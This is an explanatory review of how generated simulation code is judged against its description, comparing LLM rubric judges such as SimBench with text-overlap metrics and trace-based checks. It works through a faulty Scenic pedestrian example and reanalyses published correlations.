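# Using a language model to judge whether generated simulation code matches its description

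## What is being judged, and by what

A simulation program models how a situation changes over time, such as cars moving along a street, a robot arm lifting a load, or an infection spreading through a town. Engineers use such programs to test things that would be dangerous or expensive to test in reality, and social scientists use them to study populations they cannot experiment on. Writing one requires knowledge of both the subject and the simulator, the software that does the calculations. In recent years, people have begun using large language models to write these programs from plain-language descriptions. A second language model, called the judge, often decides whether the program matches the description.

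### Languages with few examples

Many simulation programs use a simulation language, which may be a library for a general language such as Python or a small separate language. PyChrono, for mechanical systems, is a Python library. Scenic, used mostly for driving scenes, is a separate language that looks like Python. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scenic* why they preferred a new language to a library. In Scenic, `Car left of spot by 0.5` places a car beside a point, whereas ordinary code would have to pick the car's model, look up its width, halve it and add the gap. Scenic is also probabilistic, so a program defines a range of possible scenes and each run draws one. A simulator such as CARLA, an open driving simulator, then plays the scene out.

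The drawback of such a language is that hardly anyone has published code in it. The public Scenic repository held 32 scenarios with both code and a description, according to *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (2023). In *David vs. Goliath* (2025), Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues assembled 146 such pairs, 29 of which they had produced from a template. By contrast, OpenAI's early code model Codex was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python. The current version of Scenic also requires `new Car` where older programs have `Car`, so a model may have learned from examples that no longer run.

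*ScenicNL* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024) generates programs in the Scenic language from the crash reports that operators of self-driving cars file in California. The system first prompts a language model to play three crash experts, who decide which objects matter. Next, the model lists what the report leaves out, such as speeds, distances and weather, and proposes a probability distribution for each gap. It then writes the program in parts, using a compiler's error messages to correct each one. The system produced syntactically correct programs 90 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for models of the same generation (GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant) given only a short account of Scenic and no sample programs.

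Newer models need less support to write simulation code. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, gives a model an overview of Scenic, the main syntax and a few examples. Most of the programs follow the language closely, and the remaining errors mostly involve difficult spatial relations and complex behaviour. Code with errors like these can still compile, so a judge has to find them.

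### A car, a pedestrian and three faults

Take this description: *A car drives at 10 m/s on a wet road. A pedestrian steps out when the car is 15 m away.* Suppose a model returns the following Scenic program.

```
param map = localPath('Town01.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town01'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

CAR_SPEED = 10

behavior Drive(speed=10):
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=speed)

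lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
spot = new OrientedPoint on lane.centerline

ego = new Car following roadDirection from spot for -40,
    with behavior Drive()

new Pedestrian right of spot by 3,
    facing 90 deg relative to spot,
    with regionContainedIn None,
    with behavior CrossingBehavior(ego, threshold=10)
```

The first three lines choose a map and load the CARLA library. The program picks a random spot on a random lane, then puts the car (`ego`) 40 m before it and a pedestrian 3 m to the right, facing the road. `FollowLaneBehavior` drives the car along its lane at a target speed. `CrossingBehavior` keeps the pedestrian still until the car comes within `threshold` metres.

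The program doesn't set the weather, which would take a line such as `param weather = 'WetNoon'` at the top. A reader who checks the code against the description will notice the omission, but someone watching a run may well miss it. According to Scenic's documentation, the default weather is picked at random from all the presets, and 15 of the 22 presets that Elmaaroufi and colleagues list have "wet" or "rain" in their names. If the draw covers that list, about two in three runs will look right by chance.

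The pedestrian starts when the car is 10 m away instead of 15. At 10 m/s, that cuts the time before the car arrives from about a second and a half to about a second. A reader can also see this fault in the code, because the wrong number is written there. If the model had written just `CrossingBehavior(ego)`, the pedestrian would behave the same way, because Scenic's source code gives `threshold` a default of 10, but only a reader who knew the library would notice. A trace, the time-ordered record of what happened in a run, shows the fault in both cases.

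`CAR_SPEED` looks like the setting for the car's speed, but nothing uses it. The car does 10 m/s only because `Drive` has a default of 10. The speed is therefore right in every run of the program as it stands, but if someone changes `CAR_SPEED` to 20, the car still does 10. A careful reader can catch this by searching the file for the name and finding no uses of it, but running the program reveals the fault only after someone changes the value.

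### Four senses of "matches the description"

The weakest standard for a match is that the program runs. Studies often report this because it is easy to check; Elmaaroufi and colleagues call a program valid if it produces no runtime errors. But a program can run without matching its description. Bauerfeind and colleagues point out that a Scenic file containing only comments compiles. In their tests, a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, had the highest compilation rate, 90 per cent, but its scenes often lacked key elements of the description or had extra ones.

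A program can also match its description in the sense of being complete, meaning that everything in the description is somewhere in the code. The pedestrian program is incomplete because it has no wet road. *Solution-oriented Agent-based Models Generation with Verifier-assisted Iterative In-context Learning* (Niu, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) checks completeness separately from execution in agent-based models, simulations in which many individuals follow simple rules and larger patterns emerge. Language models sometimes leave a function empty where the description calls for detail. If the `spread` function in a virus simulation is empty, the program will run without error but the virus will not infect anyone. Even when the best of ten attempts at each task was counted, GPT-4 on its own produced programs that executed in 78 per cent of cases and had no such omissions in 74 per cent.

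Behaving correctly is a stricter requirement than containing the right parts. The pedestrian program would pass a checklist of parts because it contains a pedestrian and a trigger, but the pedestrian steps out too late.

Finally, the program may have to stay correct when someone changes an input. This matters more for simulations than for most code, because people write simulations to ask "what if". Elmaaroufi and colleagues give such questions as a main reason to generate a program rather than a single fixed scene. If the program doesn't apply the change, a user who doubles `CAR_SPEED` to see whether the pedestrian survives will get an answer for the old speed, with no sign of the error. In a related check for models that add a policy to an existing simulation, Niu and colleagues have human evaluators confirm that the added states and activities are actually used during the run.

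### Why several programs can be right

A description of one or two sentences cannot specify everything a simulator needs. *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* distinguishes two gaps. The writer of the program fills the gap between the English and the code by choosing ranges for distances and speeds and a way of finding a suitable place on the map. Scenic fills the gap between the code and the scene by drawing particular values from those ranges. The pedestrian description doesn't specify the town, the make of car, whether the car brakes, or whether it is already doing 10 m/s when the scene opens, so programs can differ on all these points and still be correct.

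Other gaps come from ambiguous wording in the description. "15 m away" could mean from the front bumper or from the middle of the car. Scenic measures from the car's position, which Fremont and colleagues define as its centre. "Wet road" could refer to the road's appearance, its grip, or both. According to CARLA's *Python API reference* for version 0.9.11, the weather settings affect only the colour camera's images, not vehicle physics. Tyre friction is a separate property of each wheel. Setting the weather to `WetNoon` is therefore enough to test whether a camera system can spot a pedestrian against a shiny road, but it has no effect on whether the car can stop in time. Whether a judge is right to fault a program for leaving friction unchanged depends on the purpose of the test, which is missing from the description.

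Sometimes the right fix is to change the description. When Bauerfeind and colleagues reused scenarios from an earlier dataset, they found that the code and text often disagreed, and repaired some pairs by rewriting the text.

### Unit tests and text overlap

Programmers usually check ordinary code with unit tests, which call a piece of code with a known input and compare the output with a known answer. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of language models as judges of software, notes that good tests take substantial human effort even for ordinary code. Tests for simulations are harder to write. The pedestrian program produces positions and speeds, ten times a second at Scenic's default setting, with no known answer to compare them to, so the tester must decide which of them count and how much deviation to allow. Each run also draws a new scene, so one pass proves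 little, and the faulty program would pass a test for a wet road most of the time. A test that fits one correct program may also fail on another that uses different names or brings the pedestrian in from the left.

Researchers therefore borrowed measures from machine translation. These compare the text of the generated program with a reference program, an expert's correct program for the same description. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in the generated text also occur in the reference, and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. CodeBLEU adds a comparison of the code's grammatical structure and of how data moves through it. Edit similarity counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other:

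edit similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer text)

A faulty program can score high on this measure, as the pedestrian program shows. Repairing it takes 36 character changes: 26 for the weather line, 9 to pass `CAR_SPEED` to `Drive`, and 1 to turn a 10 into a 15. The repaired program is 542 characters long, so the faulty one scores 1 − 36/542, or 0.93. The best averages in Bauerfeind and colleagues' model ranking were around 0.66. The wrong trigger distance, which makes the pedestrian step out a third too late, lowers the score by less than 0.002. Different variable names in a correct program would lower it far more.

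Text overlap may help to choose between models, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular program is right. Bauerfeind and colleagues compared four text measures with the ratings of 11 researchers. Averaged over 30 descriptions, edit similarity had a correlation of 0.85 with the researchers' view of which models were better, although the study compared only five models. For individual programs, the correlations of the four measures were only between 0.20 and 0.34.

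Studies of generated simulations have also had trouble scoring code by its similarity to a reference program. Niu and colleagues used CodeBLEU but gave less weight to plain word overlap, because the order in which a program defines its objects doesn't affect the outcome. With their full system, 96 per cent of GPT-4's programs ran, but the average CodeBLEU score was only 53 out of 100. Elmaaroufi and colleagues tried automatically tuning prompts so that each section of the program would match the reference text exactly, and got no correct programs.

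### The judge

A language model can compare a program with its description directly, without a reference text. The appeal is partly practical. He and colleagues cite a survey in which 84 per cent of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it takes. In their general definition, a judge receives an item and a set of criteria, sometimes with a reference solution, and returns a result, which may come with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. It can assess one item alone, compare two, or rank several. Of the 42 studies they review, 27 deal with generated code, and their classification has no separate entry for simulation programs. Much of the evidence about judges therefore comes from ordinary code and may not apply to simulation code.

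A judge can use only what it learned in training and what is in its prompt, which contains the instructions, the description, the program, and anything else the user supplies. Priming means adding a manual for the simulation language, scored examples, or both. The prompt may also contain a reference program or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points or levels for each. SimBench, a benchmark for PyChrono programs, includes a rubric in the judge's prompt.

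A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it computes a number *z* for every possible next token. It then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a judge is about to write a score, the only likely tokens are 7 and 8, and *z* is higher by one for 7. The judge writes 7 about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time at 0.2. A lower temperature makes the scores more consistent but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

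A judge can give a score or a yes/no verdict. Scores are useful for comparing models, but anyone who wants to use a particular program needs a verdict, and turning a score into a verdict requires a pass mark. Elmaaroufi and colleagues wrote a five-point accuracy scale for human experts, on which a program gets 4 if it lacks only minor details. A judge using that scale might treat the wet road as a minor detail, overlook the other two faults and give the pedestrian program a 4. If the pass mark is 4, the judge has approved a program that does not match its description, which is a false acceptance. Raising the pass mark to 5 would prevent this, but then a correct program could fail because the judge took off a point for tyre friction that nobody had asked for, which is a false rejection.

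## The case for a judge that reads the code and scores it on a rubric

One view is that a judge can serve much of the purpose of a test. It reads the program without running it, takes off points for each fault, and gives its reasons along with the total. SimBench, which compares language models on how well they write PyChrono programs, is the fullest attempt at this.

The first argument for such a judge is that it saves time. To find out whether a PyChrono program behaves correctly, an expert has to run it and examine the result, or write tests for that one scenario, and a long physical simulation makes every run slow. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) describes a ladder of checks that researchers use on generated simulation models, from text similarity and whether the model runs up to consistency with the specification and statistical equivalence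 with a reference model. The evaluations it reviews cover only one or two cases each, or small queueing models.

A pass/fail result also leaves out most of what an expert could say about a program. A program with one wrong function name can crash and get the same fail as an empty file. When nearly every program fails, the results hardly distinguish the models. Chrono experts checked 1,938 SimBench programs from 19 models, and only 104 passed, about one for each task. Six models tied with three passes each, but their average scores from the judge range from 22 to 38 out of 100. The developers could also see from the scores which tasks are hard. Programs for a lidar, a laser range sensor, average 23 points, while those for the easiest vehicle average 59.

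A judge that has read the code can also give reasons for its score and point to where the code needs to change. A failed test may show an engineer that a pedestrian stepped out too late, but not which line to fix.

### From a request to a score

SimBench covers 34 systems: 14 vehicles, six robots, five systems of rigid moving parts, five with flexible parts, and four built around sensors. Each has three tasks, called turns. In the first turn, a model writes a program from a loosely worded request. In the second and third, it receives an existing program, which may contain errors, and must fix and modify it. For the Mars rover Curiosity, the expert-written reference program for the first turn puts the rover on flat ground and starts turning its wheels after one second. The second turn adds a long box for the rover to cross, and the third mounts a lidar on the rover.

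The developers ran the judge with three prompts. The fullest contains the program, the reference program and an excerpt of about 4,000 tokens from the PyChrono manual. Another leaves out the manual, and the third leaves out the reference program. None contains the description the program was written from. The judge can infer what the program was supposed to do if the prompt includes the reference program. If it has only the manual, it can check whether a rover program uses PyChrono properly, but not whether the program was supposed to simulate a rover.

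All three prompts use the same rubric, with small changes of wording. The judge starts from 100 points and deducts.

| Category | Points | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 40 | 15 for each missing essential component; 10 for a component with wrong settings or without important details; 5 for a minor omission |
| Correctness | 30 | 15 for each wrong PyChrono call that could change the simulation's behaviour; 10 for a logical error; 5 for a minor inaccuracy |
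| Code quality | 10 | 5 to 10 for poor readability or structure; 5 for too few comments |
| Efficiency | 10 | 5 for each unnecessary calculation or piece of redundant code; 3 for a missed optimisation |
| Error handling | 5 | 5 for having none; 3 for poor handling of unusual cases |
| Visualisation | 5 | 3 to 5 for an inadequate set-up; 2 for a minor problem |

Up to 30 of the rubric's 100 points depend mostly on how well the program is written, so a program that does exactly what the description asks can still lose them. A program that can't run because of a single wrong call may lose only 15.

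The rubric also leaves the judge a lot of discretion. In the pedestrian program with three faults, the judge could count the wet road as a missing component, for 15 points, or as a minor omission, for 5. The wrong trigger distance could lose 5 points as a minor inaccuracy, or 25 if the judge deducts once for a wrong setting and again for a wrong call. The unused `CAR_SPEED` is redundant code, for 5. The judge could therefore follow the rubric and give a score anywhere from 55 to 85.

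To settle the prompt's wording, the developers took five reference programs, made five faulty variants of each, and adjusted the prompt with guidance from experts. They set the judge's temperature to 0.2, which keeps repeat variance down but doesn't reveal how large it is. A model's overall score is the plain average over all 102 tasks:

*S* = (1/102) × Σᵢ Σₜ *s*ᵢₜ

Here *s*ᵢₜ is the judge's score for system *i* (1 to 34) at turn *t* (1 to 3). Vehicles are 14 of the 34 systems, so they get about 41 per cent of the weight. The benchmark's ranking of models gives the five groups equal weight instead, which changes some models' scores by more than a point.

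### A rover program that scored 64

The developers published the judge's full feedback on one program, Claude Sonnet 4's answer to the third turn of the rover task. The judge took off 36 points. It deducted ten under completeness because the lidar lacked two settings, the spread of its beam and the way it reports returns, and another ten under correctness for the same two settings. The other deductions were for comments (5), error handling (5), a missed optimisation (3) and visualisation (3).

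Two of these deductions penalize Claude's program for omissions that the reference program shares. The judge said that the reference handles errors and Claude's program doesn't, but neither program has any error handling. The judge also objected that Claude's program leaves shadows switched off, but the reference does too, with the same comment explaining why.

The judge also missed something. In the reference program, the tenth value passed to the lidar is the shape of its beam. Claude's program omits the shape, so the next value, 2, ends up in the tenth place. This looks like the kind of wrong call for which the rubric deducts 15 points, but the feedback doesn't mention it. One program isn't enough to establish how often a judge makes such mistakes, but an engineer should still check the judge's reasons against the code before acting on them.

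The same program gives reason to doubt SimBench's finding that models work much better when they have existing code to build on. The developers base this on the scores of 33 models, which rise by 29 points on average from the first turn to the second and then fall by 6 in the third. They may be right, but part of the rise probably comes from copying. The older parts of Claude's program match the reference almost line for line, including the comments, so the code that Claude received must have been close to the reference. For the rover's second turn, the expert only had to add a box, move the starting point and simplify the steering. A model that returned its input unchanged would have kept nearly all the components that the judge checks for.

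### What the correlation of 0.69 measures

The developers tested the judge by comparing its scores with the experts' verdicts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the same items. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation with pass rate |
|---|---|
| Judge with reference program and manual | 0.69 |
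| Judge with reference program only | 0.57 |
| Whether the program compiles | 0.49 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.42 |
| Judge with manual only | 0.26 |
| ROUGE | 0.15 |

The developers use this evidence to propose the judge as a practical substitute for expert checks when those are too expensive. They present the correlations as calculated over all 1,938 programs, each with its own score and verdict. If that were right, a high score for an individual program would be fairly good evidence that it works.

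The numbers point to something else. The developers also published the average of each measure for each of the 19 models, and those averages are enough to reproduce the correlations. Ranking the models by pass rate and by average judge score, with tied models sharing a rank, gives 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.57, 0.49, 0.42 and 0.15 for the other measures that the developers discuss, matching every one to two decimal places. (The 0.26 for the manual-only judge comes from the same averages.)

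A correlation of 0.69 over single programs would also be close to impossible, because so few of them pass. Let *p* be the share that pass, and scale the ranks from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Suppose the judge is perfect and puts every working program above every faulty one. The working programs then fill the top of the ranking and have an average rank of 1 − *p*/2, while the faulty ones average (1 − *p*)/2. The difference is always ½, so the covariance between passing and rank is *p*(1 − *p*)/2. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for passing and √(1/12) for the ranks, gives the ceiling:

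highest possible correlation = √(3*p*(1 − *p*))

With 104 passes in 1,938 programs, the ceiling is 0.39 without tied scores. Ties can raise it, but reaching 0.69 would require nearly nine in ten programs to have the same score. That is impossible here because the scores average about 20 in one turn and 50 in the next.

So 0.69 measures how well the judge ranks models, which is useful for choosing one, but 19 models is a small sample. Rough 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0.3 to 0.9 for the judge and about 0 to 0.8 for compiling, so the judge's lead over a simple compile check could be luck. The pass rates are also unreliable, since one more pass would have lifted the last-placed model into a seven-way tie.

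A rubric judge is much less useful for checking a single program. Bauerfeind and colleagues found a similar gap for text measures on Scenic code. The low pass rate adds another difficulty. Out of 1,000 programs with SimBench's pass rate, about 54 would work. A judge that accepts 90 per cent of working programs and only 10 per cent of faulty ones would accept 49 of those 54, but also 95 of the 946 faulty ones, so about two out of three accepted programs wouldn't work.

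That problem shrinks as the generating models improve. The 19 models date from 2023 and 2024, and the best, GPT-4o-mini, passed only 13 of its 102 tasks. If half the programs worked, nine in ten of the programs that the same imaginary judge accepted would work, and the ceiling on the correlation would rise to 0.87. Repeating the experiment with current models and reporting the results for each program would test the judge far better.

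### When the judge has only the manual

The manual-only judge matters most for everyday use, because people who ask a model for a simulation rarely have an expert's program to compare the result with. It also performed worst of the judges, and its average scores correlate at 0.94 with ROUGE, which only measures text overlap.

GPT-4o is the clearest case, with the lowest pass rate of the 19 models at two working programs out of 102. The manual-only judge still gave it the second-highest average score, 49, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it ranked first on ROUGE. GPT-4o evidently writes code that looks like PyChrono code, and a judge with no description or reference program has little else to base a score on. GPT-4o dropped to thirteenth when the judge also had the reference program.

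Having the reference didn't remove all such errors. Llama 3.1 70B came second with the fullest prompt, although only four of its programs passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourteenth, although seven of its programs passed and eleven of the other models had fewer passes.

Compile checks also miss errors, which strengthens the case for using a judge. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, produced 20 programs that compiled, ten times as many as GPT-4o, but only three of its programs passed.

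The developers see some value in the manual-only judge, since it gives roughly the same ranking as ROUGE without needing a reference program. But ROUGE was the weakest guide to pass rate in the comparison, so reproducing its ranking isn't worth much. A fairer trial would also give the judge the description. Because SimBench didn't, it can't show how well a judge does with a description and a manual but no reference program, which is the situation most users are in.

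### Agreement between judges

The developers also ran the fullest prompt with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini as judges. The three judges' scores agree closely, with Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of their order, between 0.82 and 0.95. These correlations, too, appear to compare model averages, because the highest value from any judge is 46 and single programs often score far more than that.

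The judges agree much less on the level of the scores. GPT-4.1-mini gave an average of 32, GPT-4o-mini 36 and GPT-4.1-nano 39. The seven-point gap between the lowest and highest averages is larger than the gap between first and twelfth place among the 19 models. Anyone who sets a pass mark with one judge and later switches to another will accept a different set of programs, even if both judges rank them in nearly the same order.

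Part of the agreement probably comes from the reference program. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a similar result outside code, in a benchmark where language models predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. Different judge models converged on the same rankings, which the paper attributes to scoring against a concrete reference instead of abstract ideas of quality.

Agreement can also come from shared mistakes. All three of SimBench's judges are OpenAI models, and the developers warn that judges with similar training may favour the same coding styles, answer lengths or model families. They tried to limit this by telling the judge to ignore length, comparing its rankings with those of experts on some programs held back from the tuning, and trying it on a few correct programs with an unusual structure. The published rubric takes off five points for too few comments, and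 the rover program lost those five, although the developers describe the rubric as steering the judge away from superficial signs such as the number of comments. They advise treating the scores as approximations and want to add automatic checks that don't depend on a language model.

A reference program brings a different risk, because it is only one of several correct answers and the judge may mark down the others. For controlled games, where the right answer is well defined, *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compares the generated model with one the researchers wrote. Its 11 open-ended situations allow several reasonable models, so for those it uses the comparison as a diagnostic and scores the output against a list of elements to include and unsupported assumptions to avoid. A SimBench judge has no such list. If the description leaves the lidar's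 height open and the expert happened to choose one metre, a program that chooses a metre and a half can lose points.

### Judges for other simulation languages

It is unclear whether SimBench's results hold for Scenic, for OpenSCENARIO (another format for driving scenarios) or for agent-based models. There seems to be no published test in which a judge uses both a manual for such a language and scored examples to rate programs against their descriptions. SimBench gives its judge a manual but no scored examples. Researchers who have used manuals and examples have usually given them to the model that writes the program, as in *ScenicRules*.

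*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most similar system, which generates dangerous traffic situations. A language model turns a description into code in a small scenario language, and software translates that code into Python for a simple driving simulator. A GPT model then scores the scenario code on six criteria, including fidelity to the description, whether the code can run, and completeness. Over six test scenes, code generated by DeepSeek-V3 averaged 80 points, DeepSeek-R1 74 and Qwen2.5-Plus 63. DeepSeek-V3's average fell to 71 when the researchers removed a step in which the generating model checks its output against the description.

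A judge that notices mismatches should produce a drop like that. But the experiments use the score to compare generators and don't test the judge, and six scenes are very few. One criterion is also partly circular. The system writes several versions of each scenario and keeps the one most like the others, and "voting centrality", one of the six criteria, appears to reward that same likeness. Removing the vote lowered the average to 71 as well, and some of that loss may come from this criterion.

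For Scenic, the closest thing to a rubric is one that a human applies. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) complain in *Chat2Scenic* that earlier systems for generating driving scenarios don't thoroughly evaluate whether the programs match their descriptions. In their own evaluation, a person scores each program in layers: the road, traffic lights and signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving and fixed objects, and weather and time of day. On their 123 descriptions, the best configuration scored 91 per cent for roads but only 58 per cent for objects. A developer can learn much more from these separate scores than from a single pass rate.

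Only programs that run get a layer score, which can make a weak model look better than it is. GPT-OSS 20B has a perfect score for alignment with the descriptions even though only one of its 123 programs ran, because that one was right. Gao and colleagues therefore multiply the layer score by the share of programs that run. For their best configuration, the result is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58 per cent. SimBench's judge avoids the problem by scoring broken programs too.

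*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses hand-written references instead of a judge. It compares them with what a language model extracted from 50 crash reports, and finds 99 per cent accuracy across components such as weather and time of day. This kind of comparison works well for fields with a short list of possible values, but would be much harder to apply to a pedestrian's behaviour.

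In social simulation, *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) uses two five-point scales. One measures whether the steps extracted from a description are faithful to it (average 4.8), and the other measures whether the final code follows those steps (average 4.2). A 4 on the code scale means that the program still needs small manual corrections, so a person still has work to do even when the average is good. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) recommends that modellers treat all generated code as a first draft and walk through it at every iteration, partly so that they continue to understand their own model.

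*Solver to System* (2026) also used a judge that read simulation code, for a related purpose. Language models had to spot deliberately damaged programs for solving physics equations and explain what was wrong, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the explanations. An expert independently assessed 20 of them. Of the ten written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge found false claims about the code in six and the expert in four. In this small sample, the judge was stricter and raised objections the expert didn't share.

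## The case for running the program instead

Some researchers would rather run a generated simulation than have a model read its code. People build simulations for their output, such as the moment a car reaches a pedestrian or the length of a queue at noon. On this view, a program is correct if its output fits the description, however odd the code looks.

In *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) check a program's trace event by event. They call comparing programs' code "ill-posed" because one description can have many correct programs. They also distrust summary figures such as an average waiting time, because faulty logic can happen to produce the right average, and two sensible readings of a description can produce different averages.

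Running the program also accounts for details that a reader of the code would have to know already. The effect of a line often depends on a default value, a unit or the order in which the simulator does things, and the program may not state any of these. The simulator applies them all, so they affect the trace even if nobody thought to look them up. Checking a saved trace with a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, whereas a language model judge may not.

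### Rules for a log of events

Chen and colleagues work with discrete-event simulations, in which nothing changes between events. They took seven models that experts had published, including a barbershop, a railway line and an airlift, and described each in 500 to 1,000 words. Each description also specifies a format for the program's log, where every entry gives a time, the part of the system concerned, the kind of event and the details. The code can take any form as long as it writes this log.

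In one of the seven, a sender transmits packets to a receiver and waits for an acknowledgement after each. By default, the sender needs 10 ms to prepare a packet, the channel takes 3 ms each way, and the receiver needs 10 ms to process each one. A correct log therefore shows the first packet leaving at 10 ms and its acknowledgement arriving at 26 ms. A small program can check both times from the log alone.

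The checking program first establishes whether the simulation finished without an error, stayed within the time limit and wrote a valid log. If it did, *v* is 1, and otherwise 0. The checker then applies rules about single components, such as the receiver's 10 ms, and rules about cause and effect between components, such as no acknowledgement before the packet has arrived. The score for a run is:

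score = *v* × ½ × (share of component rules met + share of cause-and-effect rules met)

These scores separate programs that merely run from programs that behave correctly. Chen and colleagues also built DEVS-Gen, a system that plans a simulation's parts before a language model writes each one. With Llama 4, every program ran and wrote a valid log, but the average behaviour score was only 0.31. With GPT-5.2, 90 per cent of runs passed the first stage and the average behaviour score was 0.87, so nearly everything that ran also behaved correctly.

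Some of the failures would be hard to spot in the code. Coding agents given the same tests sometimes wrote programs that ran without crashing but logged nothing, or nonsense, because of mistakes in the event loop. Weaker models in DEVS-Gen sometimes computed a component's output at the wrong point in the simulator's cycle. The framework sends a component's output before changing its state, and a reader who didn't know that order could miss the mistake.

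### A log for the pedestrian program

The same method works for the car and the pedestrian. The simulator knows where everything is at each step, so a tester can have it write the log whatever names the program uses. A run of the faulty program might produce these entries, among others:

```
{"time": 0.0, "entity": "road", "event": "weather",
 "payload": {"wet": false}}
{"time": 4.7, "entity": "pedestrian", "event": "start",
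 "payload": {"car_distance": 9.4, "car_speed": 10.0}}
```

The tester then turns the description into rules. The rule for distance needs some tolerance. At ten steps a second, a car doing 10 m/s moves a metre between steps, so even a correct program can start the pedestrian anywhere from 14 to 15 m. Half a metre on either side of that range allows for small differences in the simulator.

| Rule | Faulty program |
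|---|---|
| The road is wet | Fails in about one run in three |
| The car is doing 9.5 to 10.5 m/s when the pedestrian starts | Passes |
| The car is 13.5 to 15.5 m away when the pedestrian starts | Fails |

If the weather and the speed count as component rules and the distance counts as cause and effect, the program scores 0.25 on the formula for a dry run and 0.5 for a wet one, compared with 0.93 on edit similarity.

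### Comparing traces with a correct program

A tester who has a correct program can compare traces directly instead of writing rules. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test code for operating an X-ray instrument at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The code isn't itself a simulation, but the tests run it on a simulated copy of the instrument. The paper tests 31 models and model variants on 116 short tasks and 20 tasks with loops or conditions.

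Each entry in a trace records which setting changed, its new value and the time. Software lines up the two traces, leaving a gap wherever an entry appears in only one. The match rate is the number of pairs with the same setting and value, divided by the length of the lined-up list, including gaps. A timing score compares the pace of the matching entries.

score = 0.8 × match rate + 0.2 × timing score

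If the task involves heating, the match rate counts for 0.6 and the remaining 0.2 depends on how closely the temperature follows the reference.

In one task, the model had to write code to scan a sample over a grid of 0.3 by 0.6 mm. Athene-v2, an open model, wrote the same two loops as the reference, with the right numbers. But it used the commands `xr` and `yr`, which move the sample *by* a distance. The reference uses `xabs` and `yabs`, which move it *to* a position. Each move in Athene-v2's program therefore adds to the one before, so a sample that starts at zero ends up 1.8 mm along one axis and 3.6 mm along the other, six times the intended distance on both. The program scored 0.53.

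Text overlap doesn't pick up such differences well. On the tasks with loops and conditions, Athene-v2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both averaged 57 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, but their trace scores were 58 and 88, respectively.

Many simulations produce smooth curves instead of separate events, such as the water level in a tank. Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, compare these curves. Ten models had to write code that turns a structured plan of pumps, pipes and tanks, rather than a prose description, into a working simulation. The targets were WNTR, a Python library for water networks, and Modelica, a language in which the programmer writes equations. The researchers ran each result under the same conditions as a reference simulation and calculated an error for every component:

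error = average gap between the two curves ÷ (highest reference value − lowest reference value)

A component is correct if its error is 5 per cent or less, and the score is the share of correct components. If a tank's level moves between 2 and 4 m in the reference, the generated simulation can be off by up to 0.1 m on average and still be correct. The formula is undefined for a component whose reference curve is flat, because the range is zero.

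The results show that code can run and still score badly on the curves it produces. The researchers let a coding agent based on the model Kimi-K2.5 revise its work until the simulation ran. In Modelica, 92 per cent of the functions it wrote ran, but the score for the curves was zero. In WNTR, 94 per cent ran and the curves scored 0.375. Measures based on the code, such as whether it called the right functions, didn't correlate strongly with the scores for the curves.

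These figures come from only three water networks and four Modelica systems, and a zero doesn't mean that every component was wrong. Because water flows through the whole system, one pump with its speed in the wrong unit can change pressures and flows everywhere. The output curves then show that there is an error, but may not show where it is. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes a partial remedy for mechanical systems. It also compares output curves, but separately checks whether the generated model connects its parts in the same way as the expert's model.

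### Scripts that run and are still wrong

LAMMPS simulates the motion of atoms from scripts written in its own language. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) tests how well language models write these scripts. Eight models each wrote ten scripts for each of three descriptions, 240 in all. The easiest task was to simulate an aluminium crystal settling at room temperature. The next was to simulate heating nickel from 300 to 2,500 K, and the hardest was to simulate a niobium projectile hitting a niobium target at 2 km/s.

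Software first puts each script into a standard form by removing comments, replacing variables with their values and writing out loops in full. A parser then checks the commands against the grammar of the language. Scripts that pass run for ten steps, which takes little computing time and is enough to expose most crashes. If a script fails, the software replaces its formula for the forces between atoms with a dummy and runs the script again to see whether the formula was the only problem. Finally, experts go through a checklist of temperatures, dimensions, time steps and other settings.

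| Out of 80 scripts | Aluminium | Nickel | Niobium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the parser | 76 | 69 | 48 |
| Ran, some with dummy forces | 67 | 57 | 13 |
| Correct as written | 58 | 23 | 1 |

Twelve of the 13 niobium scripts that ran were therefore not correct as written. (For the three models from 2026, the bottom row relies on an automated checklist that experts haven't yet confirmed.)

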